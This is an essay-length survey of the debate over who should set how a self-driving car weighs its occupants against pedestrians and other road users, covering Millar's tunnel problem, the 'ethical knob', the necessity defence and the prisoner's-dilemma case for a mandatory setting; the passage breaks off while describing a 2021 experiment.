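# Who should decide how a self-driving car weighs its occupants against people outside it

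## What is being decided, and who could decide it

A self-driving car's software predicts what everyone nearby will do in the next few seconds, works out several paths the car could take, and picks one. Usually at least one path is safe for everybody. When none is, the choice of path also determines who bears the remaining danger. It may fall on the occupants (anyone riding in the car, whether they own it, drive it or have paid for a trip) or on outsiders (pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles). Since about 2014, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued over who should set the balance between the two groups.

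An early case comes from *An ethical dilemma* (2014), an article by the philosopher Jason Millar for the robotics news site Robohub. A car with one person aboard is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs across, trips, and lies in the middle of the lane just before the entrance. The car can hit the child, who will die, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel, which will kill the passenger. Millar called this the tunnel problem. He complained that people had debated what the car should do but had hardly asked who should decide it, as if that were obviously the designers' job. He thought the passenger should decide, since for them the choice is "effectively an end-of-life decision". The child's life also depends on that choice, and nobody can consult the child.

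Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, set out three situations that later writers have reused:

- The car can kill several pedestrians or one passer-by.
- The car can kill one pedestrian or its own passenger.
- The car can kill several pedestrians or its own passenger.

In *The Ethical Knob*, the Bologna legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) point out that when a car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, the passenger's life is not at stake, so a preference for or against the passenger cannot guide the choice. Whether a car should run over five strangers or one is a real question, but it is separate from how the car should weigh its occupants against people outside it.

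The weighting is how much harm to an occupant counts relative to the same harm to someone outside when the car's software compares manoeuvres. Suppose the car must kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. A weighting of one treats them alike and leaves the choice tied, while a weighting of two makes the car hit the pedestrian. If there are ten pedestrians, the car with a weighting of two swerves and kills its passenger, because ten outweighs two. Only a weighting above ten would save the passenger. A car that protects its passenger "at all costs", a phrase from the 2015 surveys, has in effect a weighting with no upper limit. Any factory weighting above one is an occupant-protective default.

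### From crash dilemmas to everyday risk

These scenarios stipulate who will die, which is information no car has on a real road. Bonnefon and colleagues conceded this and offered a more realistic example, asking whether a car may swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, given that its passenger is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the rider is to survive being hit by the car.

The usual measure for comparing outcomes like these is expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose swerving has a 10% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 30% chance of killing the rider. If the two deaths count equally, swerving has a third of the expected harm, so the car should swerve. For the car to stay on course, somebody would have to weight the passenger's death more than three times as heavily as the rider's.

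Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner on this measure at the Technical University of Munich. For each path the car might take, the planner estimates a risk for every road user. Severity depends on the speeds and masses of the colliding parties and on the angle and area of impact. They argue that planning this way replaces the life-and-death choice with the question of who bears how much risk. They cite a European Commission expert group that regards the crash dilemma as a limit case of risk management.

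The question of how to weigh occupants against people outside the car comes up constantly in ordinary driving, long before any crash. Driving faster gets the occupants home sooner but makes any collision more severe, especially for pedestrians, who have no bodywork to protect them. Following closely saves the occupants a little time but puts the people in the car ahead at greater risk. Lane position is the clearest case. When a car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, moving further from the lorry brings it closer to the cyclist.

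Overtaking a cyclist shows the same thing over a few seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm* has the car compare pulling out with staying behind, and reject pulling out if the risk exceeds a set maximum and a safer path exists. In a simulation, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) put a car behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. Software trained without ethical constraints steered sideways until it no longer predicted a collision, then immediately tried to overtake through an uncomfortably small gap. The constrained version stayed behind, which would have delayed its occupants but disturbed the cyclist less.

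Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, prefers the example of an unprotected left turn, made across oncoming traffic. Any one such turn carries negligible risk, but across a large fleet the risks add up to a number of injuries that its designer can predict. The fleet could avoid many of them by driving around the block. The turn endangers the occupants too, so it is not a pure trade-off between them and people outside the car. But the occupants get most of the time saved, while people in the oncoming cars share the danger and gain nothing.

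Even in ordinary driving, the way a car weighs risk can shift some of it between its occupants and people outside. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, simulated 683 traffic scenarios, including junctions, merges and motorway driving. They set the same car to minimise its own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. In one left turn at a T-junction, the car minimising only its own risk went ahead of an approaching vehicle. With either of the other aims, it stopped and let the vehicle pass. Over all the scenarios, switching from minimising its own risk to minimising the average raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to others produced the highest total risk, because it increased the car's own risk so much. The simulated vehicles did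 not react to the car, and the researchers assigned by hand how well other road users could predict its movements, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the percentages.

According to the same paper, most planners in the research literature either count risk only from the car's side or assume that it is the same for both parties, which is plainly false when one party is on a bicycle. A maker, the company that designs the driving software, could therefore ship software that favors occupants by default, without anyone having chosen that.

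Someone has to decide how a self-driving car weighs its occupants against people outside it, even if crash dilemmas are rare. Bonnefon and colleagues argued that rare events will happen once millions of cars are on the road, and that programmers must write some rule for them in any case. Everyday risk is a better reason. The weighting affects how a car overtakes and how it handles every junction, so over a large fleet, even slightly favouring the occupants will cause injuries to other people.

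### The candidates

Bonnefon and colleagues named three groups who might decide: the consumers who buy the cars, the manufacturers who program them, and the government. That list now looks incomplete because it doesn't separate the car's owner from its occupant, who may be different people, and it omits the fleet operator, a company that runs driverless cars as a taxi service and may or may not have designed their software. That makes five candidates: the occupant, owner, manufacturer, fleet operator and government.

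Writers on the subject call a weighting chosen by the occupant or owner a "personal ethics setting", and one that the law requires in every car a "mandatory ethics setting", shortened here to "personal setting" and "mandatory setting". The ethical knob in the 2017 paper's title is a personal setting in the form of a dial that runs from altruist through impartial to egoist.

Several of the candidates already have a share in the decision. Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that balancing safety, speed and ethics currently falls mainly to the vehicle's designer. The state also has a share, since Geisslinger and colleagues note that speed limits and rules on safe distances implicitly weigh acceptable risk against the flow of traffic. Buyers could have one without adjusting any setting themselves. Contissa and colleagues point out that if makers sold cars with different fixed weightings, choosing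 a car would be much like choosing a setting. They expect that market to push makers towards protecting the passenger, because the passenger is the customer.

Himmelreich argues that even if everyone agreed on what cars should do, it would still be an open question whether a private company had the authority to make them do it. He sees this as a problem of political philosophy, about how people who disagree for good reasons can make rules for a road they all use. He suggests letting passengers set some of the driving parameters, which would respect their autonomy, but also using government regulation or public deliberation, which would make a company's decisions more democratic.

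Who could decide depends on the kind of car. Most of the early debate was about privately owned cars with an automated driving system, software that does all the driving within set conditions while no human supervises. The owner of such a car is often also its occupant, and could choose a weighting in advance. But owners also lend their cars, and they carry friends and children who have had no say. Contissa and colleagues imagine a user turning a knob that sets the weighting when there is a child on board. That user would be deciding for the child as well as for everyone outside the car.

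With driver assistance, by contrast, the software steers and brakes while a human must supervise and stays legally responsible. The driver formally decides and can overrule the car at any moment, but the maker sets much of the everyday distribution of risk because its software controls following distance and lane position for long stretches. The maker also chooses which options appear in the menu. In an emergency, the driver may not have time to overrule the car.

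In a robotaxi the rider neither owns the car nor drives it. Lin, a philosopher whose objections come up below, described a customer setting the car "(which he paid for)" to value his own life above others. Having paid for the car is part of the intuitive case for owner control, and it doesn't apply to someone who has paid only for a fifteen-minute trip. Millar's reason holds up better, because the rider's life is at stake whoever owns the car. But acting on it would mean asking a life-and-death question in a booking app, or storing each customer's answer and changing the car's ethical settings between fares. The fleet operator, unlike a private owner, can also see how many injuries a maneuver such as a left turn leads to across all its cars.

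### How the debate developed

Millar's tunnel article appeared in June 2014. That August, Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, attacked adjustable settings in WIRED. He wrote that a setting might relieve the maker of responsibility, but only by passing it to the customer, and that an injury someone foresaw when choosing a setting might count as premeditated. The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need 'adjustable ethics' set by owners* instead recommended owner control as a way to shift liability from the car maker. In September, Millar (2014), in *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics*, compared the maker to a doctor who treats a patient without informed consent, and proposed that the law could regard a failure to ask the user as a product defect. By 2015 he had turned the idea into an academic paper on technology as a "moral proxy", which urged designers to build in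 options where they reasonably could.

The debate had so far been largely between the customer and the company. Surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, published in *Science* in 2016, widened it to include everyone else. Their American respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a greater number, and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. If people choose cars that way, a buyer's personal setting can put other people at risk.

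Gogoll and Müller argued in a 2016 paper that personal settings would lead to outcomes society does not want, and that a mandatory setting that minimises harm is in everyone's considered interest. Contissa and colleagues responded in 2017 by proposing the knob, and they made a legal argument for it. Many legal systems have a necessity defence, a rule that can excuse or justify harming another person to escape a grave present danger. A passenger whose own life is at risk might be able to invoke it, but a programmer who made the same choice while in no danger might not.

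Public bodies began writing rules at about the same time, mostly in terms of risk. Germany's ethics code for automated driving, published in June 2017, a few months before the knob paper, contains the phrase "balancing risks". The UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which drafts vehicle regulations that many countries adopt, stated that an automated vehicle shall not cause "any non-tolerable risk". Germany passed a statute on driverless operation in 2021. Engineers began working on how to distribute risk in the same years, and the planners described above are part of that work.

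Driverless cars came into public use before this question was settled. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It also plans a German service, starting with mapping and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*). Waymo's occupants are paying passengers, and the company both designs the driving software and runs the fleet, so two of the five candidates to decide are, in its case, the same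 company.

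## The case for letting the occupant choose

The argument for letting the occupant decide starts with the implantable defibrillator, which Millar (2015) considered in *Technology as Moral Proxy*. The device shocks a patient's heart when it falls into a deadly rhythm. While it is on, it will try to resuscitate her whenever her heart fails, and turning it off has the same effect as a do-not-resuscitate order. Whoever controls the switch therefore decides how the patient may die, and the device will carry out that decision when nobody can ask her what she wants.

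Hospitals have long relied on proxies to decide for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. A good proxy passes on what the patient would have wanted and adds no preferences of his own. Millar proposed judging devices by the same standard. His argument does not require an implant to have a mind, only to act on behalf of whoever chose its settings.

Millar then returned to the tunnel, where a car must hit a child or kill its own passenger. Suppose engineers at Google have programmed the car to protect its passenger whenever the car is not legally at fault. The car then acts as Google's proxy, and it will override a passenger who believes he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar calls this paternalism, the medical term for making a patient's decisions without her consent. He thinks it is paternalism even if the engineers guess the passenger's preference correctly, because they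 left the passenger out of the decision. On this view, the passenger should decide because his life is the one at risk.

This argument applies to default settings as well as to the options a buyer is offered. Consent has to be informed, so a factory setting the buyer has never heard of is not her choice, even if she could have changed it. Millar would prefer that users switch such settings on explicitly. By that standard, a maker wrongs its customers if it doesn't tell them that the car protects occupants by default, even though that default favours them.

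In his Robohub article, Millar conceded that a car cannot ask its user about every possible crash. He again borrowed from medicine, where doctors seek explicit consent only when the stakes warrant it. Where the car does ask, he expected people to differ. A very old driver might always choose to die for a child, and a committed animal lover might choose to hit the wall rather than a deer. He considered these choices reasonable because he thought the tunnel problem had no correct answer.

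The obvious weakness of the comparison with medicine is that a patient who refuses resuscitation gives up only her own life, whereas the passenger's choice in the tunnel also affects a child. The philosopher Roger Crisp discussed Millar's proposal in *The Tunnel Problem*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, and a reader there suggested a closer comparison. Two patients need the same donated organ, and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Most people in that position would keep the organ for themselves. Millar compares the passenger's claim with the company's, and the passenger's is stronger, but this comparison leaves out the child's claim.

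His argument still works for risks that people take on themselves. An occupant who would rather die than kill a child has a strong claim to a car that respects that choice, which leaves nobody outside the car worse off. Another reader of Crisp's post remarked that it isn't really self-sacrifice if the car chooses to kill you, which is a good reason to let the occupant choose. Consent gives much less support to an occupant who wants the car to hit the child.

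### How the ethical knob works

Contissa and colleagues would let the occupant choose whether the car favours its passengers, people outside it, or neither. In its simplest form, their "ethical knob" has three positions. The car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people on the altruist setting, minimises deaths regardless of who dies on the impartial setting, and always saves its passengers on the egoist setting.

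If the car must kill either its only passenger or one pedestrian, the altruist car kills the passenger and the egoist car kills the pedestrian. The impartial car faces a tie, which Contissa and colleagues would break at random or by a fixed presumption for one side. If there are several pedestrians, the altruist and impartial cars kill the passenger, and the egoist car kills all the pedestrians. When the passenger is safe and the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it hits the passer-by at every setting of the knob.

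They see a practical advantage in letting an occupant adjust the setting for age, life expectancy or the number of people aboard, or extend the egoist position to cover family members. They also expect people to accept self-driving cars more readily if each person can follow their own convictions, and fear that a compulsory impartial setting would put many people off.

The outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, so the proposal also includes a knob that turns continuously. Its position, x, runs from 0 to 1 and sets the weight of an occupant's life. An outsider's life gets the remaining weight, 1 − x. At x = 0.6, the outsider's weight is 0.4, so the occupant's life counts one and a half times as much. For each manoeuvre, the software multiplies the weight of the life at risk by the probability of death, and it picks the manoeuvre with the lower result.

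In their example, swerving would kill the occupant with a probability of 0.5, and going straight would kill an outsider with a probability of 0.9. With the knob at 0.6:

- Swerving costs 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.
- Going straight costs 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The car swerves, even though its occupant has set it to favour himself. If the outsider's probability of death is 0.7 instead, the weighted risk of going straight falls to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the car goes straight. With equal weights it would still have swerved, because the weighted risk would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for swerving and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for going straight. The setting therefore exposes an outsider to a 70% chance of death to spare the occupant a 50% chance.

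A general rule follows. Let p be the occupant's probability of death if the car swerves, and q the outsider's if it goes straight. The car goes straight when (1 − x)q is less than xp. Dividing both sides by xq gives the condition:

p/q > (1 − x)/x

At 0.6, the car swerves only if p/q is below two thirds. It therefore swerves when the outsider's risk is 0.9, which makes p/q about 0.56, but goes straight when that risk is 0.7, which makes p/q about 0.71.

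| Knob position (x) | Weight of occupant's life relative to outsider's | Car goes straight if occupant's risk exceeds this share of outsider's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 300% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.0% |

Small turns of the knob have a much larger effect near the egoist end. Turning it from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the occupant's relative weight from 1 to 1.5, while turning it from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the weight from 19 to 99.

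Contissa and colleagues give an example at each of these extreme settings. At 0.95, going straight is certain to kill a pedestrian, while swerving has a 10% chance of killing the passenger. The weighted expected harm is 0.095 for swerving and 0.05 for going straight, so the car goes straight and kills the pedestrian. It would do the same for any risk to the passenger above about 5.3%. In the 99-to-1 example, swerving has only a 2% chance of killing the passenger, but that is above the threshold of about 1%, so the car again goes straight. Over a hundred such encounters it would kill a hundred pedestrians, whereas swerving every time would kill about two passengers.

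When more people are involved, the software multiplies each side's value by the number of people at risk on that side. (Contissa and colleagues prefer adding up expected deaths in this way to the philosopher Derek Leben's rule, which considers only whoever is worst off.) With four occupants and two outsiders, the values of 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight become 1.20 and 0.72, so the car goes straight. Equal weights would have narrowly led to the same choice, since swerving would cause 2.0 expected deaths and going straight 1.8.

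A moderate setting is also less selfish than it sounds, because the calculation includes the number of people who would die. If either choice is certain to kill, a car set to 0.6 will kill one pedestrian to save its passenger but will not kill two, because two pedestrians weighted at 0.4 each outweigh one passenger at 0.6. On the continuous knob, only x = 1 matches the simple knob's egoist position, which saves the passenger however many others die.

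Contissa and colleagues designed the knob for unavoidable accidents, but the condition depends only on the ratio of the two risks, so the same setting would also apply to tiny risks. Suppose a car is passing between a lorry and a cyclist. Keeping closer to the lorry gives the occupant a one-in-ten-million chance of death, and keeping closer to the cyclist gives the cyclist a three-in-ten-million chance. The ratio is one third, so an impartial car moves towards the lorry, while a car set to 0.8 moves towards the cyclist. Someone who turned the knob with an unavoidable accident in mind could also be changing how the car passes every cyclist.

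A reader of *The Tunnel Problem* proposed a similar case about speed. Carmakers discover that driving at 80% of the speed limit would prevent almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, so they reprogram their cars to do this, and journeys take 25% longer. Should owners be able to override the change if they stay within the limit? The reader thought most owners would override it, because drivers already risk other people's lives to save time. In this case, the occupant's choice looks much less like a patient's decision about her own treatment.

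### The necessity defence

The main argument for the knob is legal. Contissa and colleagues begin with a human driver who did nothing to create the danger. If he kills a pedestrian because swerving would have killed him instead, he can plead necessity. The rules vary between countries, but Contissa and colleagues identify two common requirements. The accused must have faced a present danger of serious bodily harm that he did not voluntarily cause and could not otherwise avoid, and his response must have been proportionate to that danger. They think the plea protects the driver even if several pedestrians die.

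Now suppose a programmer, who was never in danger herself, wrote the same choice into the car. In legal systems that accept necessity from a person who acts to save somebody else, she might escape punishment whichever of two lives she chose to save. Elsewhere her defence would be doubtful either way, because she would be choosing arbitrarily between two people. Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction would accept a program that killed several pedestrians to save one passenger. A driver could therefore escape punishment for a choice that would convict a programmer. The knob gives the choice back to the occupant, whose own life is at stake, so he may be able to use the necessity defence.

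An occupant who chooses the car's behaviour beforehand loses a defence that a human driver has. A driver who stays on course and hits several pedestrians, when he could have swerved into one passer-by, can argue that he let people die but did not actively kill anyone. The occupant cannot argue this, because he chose going straight as deliberately as he might have chosen swerving. This is why the knob has no effect when the occupant is safe, and the car minimises deaths.

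Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who argued in 2017 that the law does not generally allow anyone to kill an innocent person to save others, and who therefore rejected programming cars to minimise deaths. His objection supports the knob if it applies only to programmers, but it can apply to occupants too. In the best-known English case, from 1884, two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed a dying companion for food. The court convicted them of murder even though they were starving and in mortal danger. In a country that follows that rule strictly, neither the programmer nor the occupant could plead necessity, so the knob would not restore that defence.

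Santoni de Sio turned to legal doctrine hoping that people who disagree about morality could still agree on an answer. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* argues that his answer does not secure that agreement. If that is right, the law of necessity cannot settle the moral question of how far people may go to save themselves.

The case for the knob also depends on what kind of defence necessity is. Lawyers distinguish a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which leaves the act unlawful but clears the person who did it. Other people may help with a justified act, so if saving the passenger by harming a pedestrian were justified, a programmer could arrange it for the passenger and nobody would need a knob. The knob makes a legal difference only where necessity is a personal excuse, available to the person in danger and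 perhaps to those close to him.

Even there, Contissa and colleagues doubt that the necessity defence would cover every setting of the knob. In their 99-to-1 example, the passenger has a 98% chance of surviving the swerve, and the pedestrian is certain to die if the car goes straight. They wonder whether necessity can apply to such a remote danger, and the requirement of proportionality suggests that it cannot. The defence does not help in everyday driving, where a knob would most often make a difference, because a car that passes slightly too close to a cyclist is not saving its occupant from any grave present danger.

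An occupant who escapes criminal punishment may still have to pay compensation. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for an egoistic setting, or cover less, because it increases the risk to third parties. Occupants would then pay something for the danger they create, but this might not change many settings. Crashes that force a choice between lives are rare, so the surcharge could be small, and a wealthy occupant could simply pay it.

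They leave it to legislators or courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable. Under their formula, a legal cap of 0.6 on the knob would stop a car with one occupant from endangering one outsider to protect the occupant, unless the occupant's own risk was more than two thirds of the outsider's. The cap would rule out both of their extreme examples, but it would still let the car kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its occupant a 70% chance of death.

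### Lin's objections

One of Lin's objections in WIRED was that a maker is still responsible for the options it offers, so owner control would not remove its liability, contrary to what The Conversation had suggested. Contissa and colleagues accept this point for illegal options. They write that if a knob allows an unlawful choice, both the passenger and the knob's designer are liable.

If necessity only excuses the occupant, the killing remains unlawful, and the maker who built the setting has no excuse because it was never in danger. This exception may cover most of the egoist half of the dial. Makers could reply that they sell cars capable of twice the speed limit without becoming accomplices to speeding. The comparison is not very close, because a powerful engine has plenty of lawful uses, while the egoist setting exists only to put the occupant's life ahead of other people's. A maker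 could avoid the problem by offering only settings that are clearly legal, but somebody would first have to determine which those are.

Lin also worried that users might choose settings that are plainly wrong. Millar agrees that there must be limits. According to *The Tunnel Problem*, he thinks it would be absurd to let someone use a program that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp asks why people's moral convictions should then count only within a certain range. If the tunnel problem has no right answer, it is hard to see what makes the sexist answer wrong.

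Crisp offers a better foundation for Millar's position. Perhaps there is a right answer that we know only roughly. We can then exclude the sexist program and let individuals choose among the answers that might be correct. This explains why the choice should have limits, but not why the occupant should make it. Not knowing the right answer is just as good a reason to hold a vote, or to ask someone with no stake in the outcome. The occupant has an obvious interest in choosing the setting that most favors occupants. If most occupants do so, everybody outside a car is less safe, which is the collective problem behind Gogoll and Müller's argument for a mandatory setting.

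Crisp suggests that, other things being equal, a self-driving car should swerve to save a child even if this kills its occupant. He reasons that hardly anyone thinks it is wrong for a driver to make this sacrifice, while many people think it is wrong to drive on, so a driver who wants to minimise her chance of doing wrong should swerve. He makes an exception for someone who steps into the road deliberately to force a car off it. If software cannot distinguish such a person from a child who has wandered into the road, he concedes that perhaps every car should carry on. One of his readers objected that swerving is admirable because it goes beyond duty, and that few people would approve of forcing it on someone. That is a fair objection to programming the sacrifice into every car, but occupants could still choose it themselves.

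Lin's objections to a menu of settings do not by themselves show that the maker would choose better. He did not propose a setting to replace the occupant's. In a later book chapter, *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, he calls a sense of ethics notoriously hard to reduce to algorithms, and he mostly raises questions for the industry to work on.

### Choosing calmly, in advance

Lin also warned that an injury might count as premeditated if the user foresaw it when choosing a setting. Contissa and colleagues instead count foresight in the occupant's favour. They argue that the necessity defence may apply because the occupant's life is at stake and he anticipated this when he set the knob.

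Whether they are right depends on why courts excuse people who kill to save themselves. One explanation is that fear overwhelms the will, and nobody can think clearly with a second left to live. That would not excuse a man who set his car to favor its occupants a week earlier, because he had time to think and was in no danger.

Another explanation is that the law cannot reasonably demand that people give up their lives for strangers. This gives the occupant a better case, because the setting takes effect only once the danger is present, and the car then does what he would have done at the wheel. It would be odd to punish him because his car reacts faster than he can. But this explanation covers only an occupant who faces death or something close to it, not one who accepts a pedestrian's certain death to avoid a 2% risk.

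Courts have occasionally accepted necessity as a justification for a calmly planned killing. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal authorised surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker one. Without it, doctors expected both to die within months. One of the judges relied expressly on necessity. But the operation was the lesser evil because it saved one twin when both would otherwise have died, and the surgeons had a court's permission before they began. No court has reviewed the decision of an occupant whose car kills a pedestrian in his place, and he has not reduced the number of deaths. If the car kills several pedestrians, he has increased it.

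There is a conflict between the two arguments for letting the occupant choose. Millar wants people to decide with full information and time to reflect, because only then is the decision their own. But the more carefully an occupant has considered the egoist setting, the less he can use panic as an excuse for choosing it. This problem doesn't arise with the altruist settings for someone travelling alone, because he needs no excuse for putting himself at greater risk. If he had friends or children aboard, he would be risking their lives too, and their consent would matter as much as his.

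A legislature could let occupants choose settings somewhat towards the egoist end by writing a permitted range into law, for example up to 0.6. An occupant who stayed within that range would not have to plead necessity. The legislature would then have to justify the range to the pedestrians and cyclists who would bear the extra risk.

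## The case for one compulsory rule in every car

Pedestrians and cyclists have reason to object to letting occupants choose selfish settings. Gogoll and Müller, who argued for a mandatory setting in 2016, held that occupants have a reason too. Anyone who rides in a car is sometimes also in the path of someone else's car. If all riders pick the setting that best protects them while riding, they may all end up in more danger. Self-interested people would then want the state to take the choice away from everyone, including themselves.

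### From free choice to a prisoner's dilemma

Gogoll and Müller begin by taking personal settings seriously, because letting each person decide seems neutral when people disagree about morality. Hübner and White (2018) reconstruct the next steps of their argument in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*. The argument assumes that cars offer only two settings, one that puts the occupants' safety above everything else and one that minimises total harm. It also assumes that some people are selfish and want only to survive, while others are moral and would risk their lives to save a greater number of people, but only if other people would do the same for them.

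Selfish people choose maximum protection for themselves, because it is safer for them whatever settings other people have. Moral people start out minimising harm, then notice that they are taking risks for neighbours who would never do the same for them, and switch. In the end every car protects its own occupants, whatever the harm to others, and more people die. Even the selfish now wish that someone had imposed the harm-minimising setting from the start. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse than if all had cooperated.

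*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) outlines Gogoll and Müller's example of three people travelling in two cars. If both cars minimise harm, a dilemma between them always ends in one death, that of the person travelling alone. If each car protects its own occupants, the pair's car would kill one person and the lone traveller's car would kill two, which averages 1.5 deaths if either car is equally likely to be the one deciding. Since any of the three could be in any seat, each person's chance of dying in the dilemma is one third under the compulsory rule and one half without it.

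Gogoll and Müller use the same reasoning to choose which rule to impose. They think someone who cannot know where he will be in a future crash should assume that he is equally likely to be anyone in it. If N people share the roads and a rule leads to D deaths a year, his own risk is D/N, so the rule with the fewest deaths is also the safest for him. Hübner and White point out that the economist John Harsanyi used this step in 1953 to argue that a just society should maximise average welfare. Gogoll and Müller's rule, which Bracanović quotes in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, is "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They want governments to make it a binding industry standard for carmakers. They doubt that carmakers would agree on a standard voluntarily, because the companies are scattered around the world and their customers would prefer something else.

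### The game in numbers

The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler game than Gogoll and Müller's. Suppose everyone owns a car and rides alone. Each car faces a dilemma r times a year on average, where r is tiny, and must kill either its occupant or two outsiders. Everyone spends the same amount of time in a car and the same amount in the path of other people's cars. An impartial car kills its occupant, because one death is fewer than two, and a selfish car kills the two outsiders.

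One person's yearly risk of death then depends on his own setting and on everyone else's:

| | All other cars impartial | All other cars selfish |
|---|---|---|
| His car impartial | r | 3r |
| His car selfish | 0 | 2r |

If all cars are impartial, he dies only when his own car meets a dilemma, so his risk is r. If all are selfish, his own car never kills him, but each dilemma kills two people instead of one, so his risk is 2r. If only his car is selfish, his risk is zero. If only his car is impartial, he bears a risk of r from his own car and 2r from everyone else's, for a total of 3r.

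Whatever others do, a person who switches to the selfish setting cuts his own risk by r, so selfishness is the dominant choice. But his switch also adds a total of 2r to other people's risk, spread so thinly that none of them would notice. In a city of a million people where r is one in a million, there is one death a year if everyone is impartial and two if everyone is selfish.

People who deal with each other repeatedly can often escape a prisoner's dilemma by punishing anyone who doesn't cooperate. That is hard on the road, where a driver rarely meets the same car twice and cannot see its setting. Charging owners more for a selfish setting could discourage it instead. Contissa and colleagues expected insurers to do this, and Sell (2023), in *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis that favours a mandatory setting, also mentions taxes. In the game, a selfish owner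 puts 2r of risk on others, twice as much as he avoids. If owners had to pay for that risk, most would switch back without a ban. The prisoner's dilemma is a good argument for a collective remedy, but a compulsory setting is only one of the options.

### When the collective loss disappears

The result depends on the car having to weigh its occupant against two outsiders. With only one outsider, the two lives count equally, and an impartial car might toss a coin. Each person then faces a risk of r/2 from his own car and r/2 from other people's, for a total of r. If every car is selfish, he faces no risk from his own car and r from other people's, so the total is the same. Each owner still gains by having a selfish car, but other people lose exactly what he gains, so a compulsory rule would make nobody safer on average.

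If a car carries more people than it threatens, impartial and selfish software both protect its occupants. The collective loss arises only when a selfish car causes more harm than it prevents. Gogoll and Müller noted that their rule might encourage people to share cars, since a fuller car is less likely to sacrifice its occupants.

Comparing only the number of people on each side makes such cases look rarer than they are. The motorcycle example has one person on each side, with a 10% chance that the passenger dies if the car swerves and a 30% chance that the rider dies if it stays on course. A car that always protects its occupant therefore triples the expected deaths. Cars also distribute risk in everyday driving, as Krügel and Uhl argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), so small choices that favour the occupant could add up to a collective loss without any dramatic crash.

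Thinking in terms of risk also shows that a slight preference for occupants does much less damage than complete egoism. A car that gives its occupant's death one and a half times the weight of an outsider's would still swerve to save two outsiders, and would do the same in the 10% and 30% case. It causes extra harm only when the expected harm to outsiders is between one and one and a half times the expected harm to its occupant. Without a rule, each owner would still want a higher weighting than his neighbours have, so the argument supports a legal limit, though not necessarily a limit of exactly one.

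### People who never ride

A pedestrian who never rides in a car is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because he has no car of his own to restrain in return for other people's restraint. In the two-outsider game, his risk is zero if all cars are impartial and 2r if all are selfish. Even in the one-against-one case, where riders face the same risk under selfish and coin-tossing cars, his own risk is r if cars are selfish and r/2 if they toss a coin. His complaint is that riders impose a risk on him for their own benefit, and an agreement that benefits all the riders does not answer it. If he bargained purely for himself, he would hold out for altruist cars, which would never kill him.

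In a footnote, Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians or only people in motor vehicles. Hübner and White reply that the argument has no principled way to exclude anyone, because each of us is as likely to be a bystander as to be in any other position.

But some people are more likely to be in one position than another. Suppose someone spends three times as long in cars as the average person but is in other cars' paths no more than average. His risk is 3r if every car is impartial and 2r if every car is selfish, so he would prefer every car to be selfish. Few people are like this, because riding in a car also puts you in the path of other cars. Still, people know roughly how much they drive and how much they walk. Hübner and White observe that Harsanyi imposed equal chances as a condition of fairness, while Gogoll and Müller treat them as a fact about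 what people can know. The assumption of equal chances is only approximately true as a fact but much more attractive as a condition of fairness, which would also protect the pedestrian. With that condition, however, the argument no longer rests on self-interest alone.

### Do people drift towards selfishness?

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the prediction that everyone ends up selfish. They asked American participants online to program a car that would meet five pedestrians in a tunnel. It could hit them or swerve into the wall and endanger its driver. Each participant played alongside three other "drivers", who were really a computer script, and found out afterwards what those drivers had chosen.

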